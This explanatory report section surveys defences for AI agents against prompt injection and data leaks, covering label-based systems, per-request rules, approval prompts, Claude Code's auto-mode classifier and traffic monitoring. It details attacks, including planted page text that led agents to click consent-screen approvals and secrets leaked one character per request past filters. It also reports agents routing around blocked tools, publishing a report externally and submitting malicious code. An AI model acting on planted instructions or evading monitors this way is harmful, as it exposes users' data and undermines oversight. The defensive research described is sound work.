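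Sometimes the planner needs information about the hidden text. Much as in *L3M*, it can then send a separate model with no tools a question with a fixed answer format, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A developer can let the planner act on the answer even though it came from an untrusted source.

FIDES also has a separate label for secrecy, which lists who is allowed to read a piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, only people who can read both may read the result. For the summary of the trip, this is:

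{user, friend} ∩ {everyone} = {user, friend}

The agent could save this summary in the user's mailbox or send it to the friend, but it couldn't post it on a public forum. This avoids SOPGuard's useless warning about the draft. But someone has to decide who may read each kind of data, which is easier for emails with named recipients than for arbitrary web pages.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat app Slack. Against an ordinary agent without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. With the label checks on, none succeeded against either this agent or FIDES, but the checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

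| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Across the four settings, the checks cut the ordinary agent's average success rate from about 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. Travel was the exception, because the rules let the agent use many of the tools even after it had read untrusted text. There, FIDES only made the job harder for GPT-4o, which often confused the variables. The reasoning model o1 handled them better and completed 68% of the travel tasks. Current models would probably do better.

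A stronger model can't recover all the tasks lost to FIDES. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of these by design. It can't distinguish a genuine bill from a fraudulent one by the label alone, since both are untrusted text containing a request for money.

Like a URL provenance rule, FIDES doesn't stop leaks through the agent's choices, such as which tools it uses and in what order. Preventing these leaks would require blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

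### Rules for each web request

ceLLMate, a Chrome extension built by Meng and colleagues, checks each request the browser sends to a website but doesn't follow data. On a shopping site, for example, a rule might let the agent view the cart and place an order of up to $50. It can also limit the number of orders, since otherwise the agent could check out two carts at $49 each.

Meng and colleagues chose web requests because rules about clicks are easy to get around. When they blocked an agent's tool for opening a site directly, the agent found the site through a search engine and clicked the result. A change to an account, however it starts, normally has to reach the website as a request.

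To interpret a request, the extension needs a list of what each type of request on that site does. Meng and colleagues want websites to publish these lists, along with sets of rules. A language model then picks the rules that fit the user's task, and the user confirms them. The model receives the user's task but no web pages, so a page can't influence its choice. In tests on shopping, travel and software sites, the best models at the time picked exactly the right rules for over 94% of tasks.

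The researchers tested ceLLMate on GitLab, a site where programmers share and edit code. They wrote 12 scripts that carried out an attacker's actions directly, as if the agent had already been completely fooled. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks, which included stealing access keys and deleting projects, when its rules allowed only reading and writing issues. It slowed page loading by 7.25% to 15%, though an agent usually spends much more time waiting for its model.

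The rules are the main reason the system is less useful. It refuses a vague request such as "purchase a coffee maker" because the user hasn't named a shop. If the model picks too few rules, the agent can't finish the task. Websites also have to do extra work. Meng and colleagues wrote 51 entries by hand for GitLab alone. Roesner and Kohlbrenner criticise the design for placing this burden on developers and relying on them to get the rules right.

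All 12 attacks required an action that the rules didn't allow. If the user lets the agent comment on GitLab issues, ceLLMate won't stop it from putting a private email in a comment, because ceLLMate checks whether the agent may comment, not where the text came from. SOPGuard would detect the email's origin but wouldn't limit an order to $50, so combining the two systems could be useful.

### Tasks that move data between sites

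Some tasks require the agent to move private data from one site to another. A user might ask it to copy a shopping list from Gmail into an Amazon cart, or to send a friend the delivery address from an online shop. SOPGuard would flag both, even if nobody had attacked the agent. Blocking them automatically would stop the agent from doing what the user asked, so SOPGuard lets the user decide.

The user may find that decision hard. SOPGuard's pop-up shows the names of the two sites, but the user already expects data to move from Gmail to Amazon, and the names would be the same if a planted instruction had added a password to the list. The user would have to check the text itself to catch the password.

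A narrower rule could help when the data has a predictable form. For the shopping list, the software could accept only product names from the shop's catalogue and quantities between 1 and 20, much as FIDES restricts the answers its planner can read. The software would then reject a password, although an attacker could still encode a little information in the choice of products. A delivery address can also follow a fixed format. But if the user asks the agent to tell a friend what their doctor wrote, the whole message is private text, and the software can check little more than who will receive it.

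## Asking the user for approval and monitoring outgoing traffic

When a user asks an agent to tell a friend what the user's doctor wrote, no fixed rule can reliably distinguish the message the user wants from one that a planted instruction has altered. The user can check the message before the agent sends it, or a person or program can monitor the agent's outgoing traffic and step in if something looks wrong. Both safeguards depend on noticing a problem that is easy to miss.

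### What a prompt has to show

To decide whether to approve a transfer, a user needs to know what data the agent will send, to whom and why. OpenAI's warning about unverified links covers the first two fairly well, because the address it displays identifies the recipient and contains the data. The user still has to recognise the data, which is difficult if it is encoded. OpenAI advises users who see something odd not to open the link and to ask for another source.

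The warning doesn't explain why the agent is trying to open the link. A reason would help, but it would usually have to come from the model, and a model following a planted instruction may give a plausible false one. The harness could instead show which page or email the link came from.

Even a good approval prompt protects the user only if the product shows it, the user understands it, and the user isn't tired of answering earlier ones. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from coding agents, which ask for approval very often.

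### Prompts that users never see

Many people turn approval prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can run almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, because otherwise it would have prompted them hundreds of times per session.

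Products also make their own exceptions. Copilot Cowork didn't ask before messaging its own user, and PromptArmor needed only that exception to steal files.

### Prompts that users can't judge

In 31 of the 290 reports, the approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. A command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

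*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, opening a harmless-looking page can be part of a leak if the agent's last nine page requests each revealed a digit of the user's phone number. Users can't see this pattern if the approval prompt shows only the latest address.

When asking for approval, commercial products mostly show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The most informative prompts show a proposed change to a file or a plan for the whole task. People seem to read plans, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably just bad, but users would have had to read them to notice.

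### Approval fatigue

Anthropic also measured how often people catch a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, and partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved about 83%. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects.

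Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also reported becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. A product that treats repeated approvals as a sign of trust may therefore be counting approvals that users gave without reading the prompts.

### Agents that press the approval button

In an agentic browser, the agent may also be able to answer a prompt meant for its user. For example, many services have a consent screen, where the account holder decides whether another company's software may access the account. This screen is an ordinary web page, so an agent that can click buttons can press the one that approves access.

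*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on a page could make an agent do this. The agents ran on the Browser Use framework with Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, in a simulated session where the user was already signed in. In the first scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page. A two-sentence note on that page presented an access request as an obstacle to the task and linked to the consent screen on another site. In the second, the user asked the agent to complete any setup tasks in a guide, and the guide gave an outside address to receive the account's future billing notifications.

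Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. In 53 of those runs, the action was approving access. The agents never attempted the action in 92 runs where harmless text replaced the note. The consent screen contained the word "privileged" in all 53 approvals, and in ten of them it also included an instruction for the reader to review the request first.

Hossen compared two defences on the consent screen, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The first was an instruction that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorise access. The second was a check by the service that owned the account. Before the agent started, the service received a record of the software and account named in the user's task, and it rejected any request that didn't match.

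| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Approvals completed when the user had asked for them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction to the model | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Check by the service | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The instruction worked much better on another version of the pages, where only one attack in ten got through. Those pages used standard consent wording and labelled the parties by their roles. A developer who tested only on them would have overestimated how well the instruction works.

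The service's check worked in both scenarios and with both models. The agents tried to complete the action in all 70 protected attack runs, and the service rejected all 103 of their requests. It allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user's task had named it.

These results come from a server that Hossen ran without a login step, using a few fixed task wordings. A real service would need a way to detect that an agent was acting for the user, and a way to check what the user had authorised through a channel that web pages couldn't influence. The attack rate also varied with the model and the note. For example, GPT-5.4 approved access in four of ten runs on the labelled pages.

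Still, the study is a strong argument for keeping approval out of the agent's reach. The approval prompt could appear in a window the agent can't operate or on the user's phone, or the service could check the request itself. Otherwise, a single click by the agent may give a stranger lasting access to the account. The stranger could then get the data directly from the service, and limits on the agent's web requests wouldn't help.

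An agent can also pass the request on to its user. In 49 of the 53 protected consent runs, the agent's final answer listed approving the access as a next step. A user who followed that advice would grant the access the service had just refused. Hossen therefore recommends that the service's decision reach the user directly instead of through the agent's summary.

The software also has to do exactly what the user approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which the executed action differed from the approved one. A harness can reduce this risk by locking in the recipient and the data when it shows the approval prompt, and asking again if either changes.

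### Predicting what a user would allow

If people tire of prompts, software could learn their preferences and answer some prompts for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this idea with 205 participants in the US.

The participants imagined training a personal assistant. For each request, they could always share the data, share it once, refuse once or always refuse. A quarter of the requests included data that the task didn't need.

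Participants' choices varied widely with the subject of the task. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but 22% of financial data. They also considered how sensitive each item was, and withheld a child's name 65% of the time. When the assistant asked for unnecessary data, the proportion of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17% to 26%.

Participants often shared too much anyway. Only 19% made appropriate choices for at least 90% of the data types they saw, and nobody did so for all of them. When participants wrongly thought a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction that makes a request for data look like part of the task.

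Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these choices. They gave a language model the person's earlier decisions, age, education and attitudes to privacy, along with recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. The predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for the quarter of requests where the model was most confident, but the user would still have to answer the other three quarters.

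About 69% of the decisions in the test were approvals, so a program that approved everything would have been right about 69% of the time. The model was right 66.9% of the time without any of the person's earlier decisions, and 77.7% of the time with their decisions from one to four earlier tasks.

The model's errors matter more here than its average accuracy. The full model would have shared about 15% of the data that people never wanted to share. The test also left out every case where the participant wanted to be asked again, which may be the hardest to predict. Because the model learns from people's choices, even perfect predictions would reproduce their oversharing.

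### Claude Code's auto mode

In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a classifier replaces most approval prompts. It reviews each tool call and blocks actions that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on August 14, 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow.

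Anthropic's main reason is that users had largely stopped reviewing prompts and approved 97% of them. Testers in the study caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring both checks would have raised this to only 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that auto mode missed. Anthropic also wants agents to work for hours without interruption.

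The classifier's strictest rule on data leaks is to never approve sending code or secrets somewhere external. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this, although no attacker was involved.

The evidence for auto mode is uneven. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded without it, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

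Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also tested the classifier with synthetic cases designed to find its weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Automatic review also takes some control away from the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey by Michael and Roesner, found that commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely adjust. A sandbox with a short allowlist partly avoids this choice.

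### What traffic logs can reveal

An ordinary network log can show which hosts an agent contacted, when, and how much data it sent, but usually not the URL path and query string, which are encrypted. To see those, a company can route the agent's traffic through a decrypting proxy or have the harness record each tool call before the request goes out.

The harness's record is also easier to interpret, because it shows what the agent had just read. A first visit to an unfamiliar host looks much more suspicious right after the agent opens a confidential document. Refused requests are useful warnings too. The 103 rejections in Hossen's study would have alerted the service to an attack before any data left.

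A log of hosts is less useful when the leak goes through a familiar site, as in the attack on Comet.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a company's agents make a million requests a day, ten of which leak data, and a detector catches all ten but also flags 1% of the harmless requests. The company's staff would receive about 10,000 alarms a day, and only about one in a thousand would be a real leak. They would probably start to ignore the alarms, much as users ignore approval prompts.

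### Requests from a vendor's servers

A company can't monitor traffic that never crosses its network, such as the requests in ShadowLeak. The company's monitor would have recorded only the employee's encrypted connection to ChatGPT, which looks much the same whether or not the agent is leaking data.

The company then depends on the vendor's records. Before giving such an agent private data, it should find out whether those records include the full address of every request and how soon the records arrive. A list of tool names isn't enough. Copilot Cowork's activity log, for example, left out the harmful part of a message. A company that runs the web tools on its own machines can keep these records itself.

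### Data spread over many requests

*Silent Egress* (Lan et al.) found that a filter checking one request at a time can also miss a secret the agent sends in pieces. A filter that looks for ten-digit phone numbers won't detect one sent as ten requests with one digit each. ZombieAgent's one-character requests would get past such a filter too.

To catch such leaks, the monitor has to consider the whole session. It could count how many addresses the agent opens on each unfamiliar host, or compare the combined requests with the private data the agent has read. But a limit on addresses low enough to catch the leak of a short password would also interrupt an agent working through an online manual, which can involve opening dozens of similar addresses on one site.

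A request cap in the harness is more dependable than an alarm because it stops the requests even if no one recognises the pattern. The monitor can then look for repeated attempts to exceed the cap.

### Official guidance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

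The NCSC advises organisations to block network access by default and allow only the connections an agent needs. If an allowlist can't provide enough control, a proxy can require manual approval for communications outside the agreed limits. This fits the evidence on approval well, because people see fewer requests and the agent can't approve its own requests, provided it has no access to the proxy's controls.

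The NCSC recommends keeping the agent's transcripts together with access logs, proxy activity and network traffic. Staff should be able to analyse these in near real time and afterwards. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, adds that organisations should protect the logs and, where possible, prevent changes to them. Each agent should have its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions apart from its user's. The NCSC suggests starting with experiments during office hours, when more people are available to watch.

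*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies including the NCSC, also asks organisations to keep track of what their agents do and to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents, from preparation to reporting.

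The NCSC also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting off its network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the program. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to do this during its tests in 2026. Staff began reviewing an agent's activity within minutes of an alert, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines. By then, the agent had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project.
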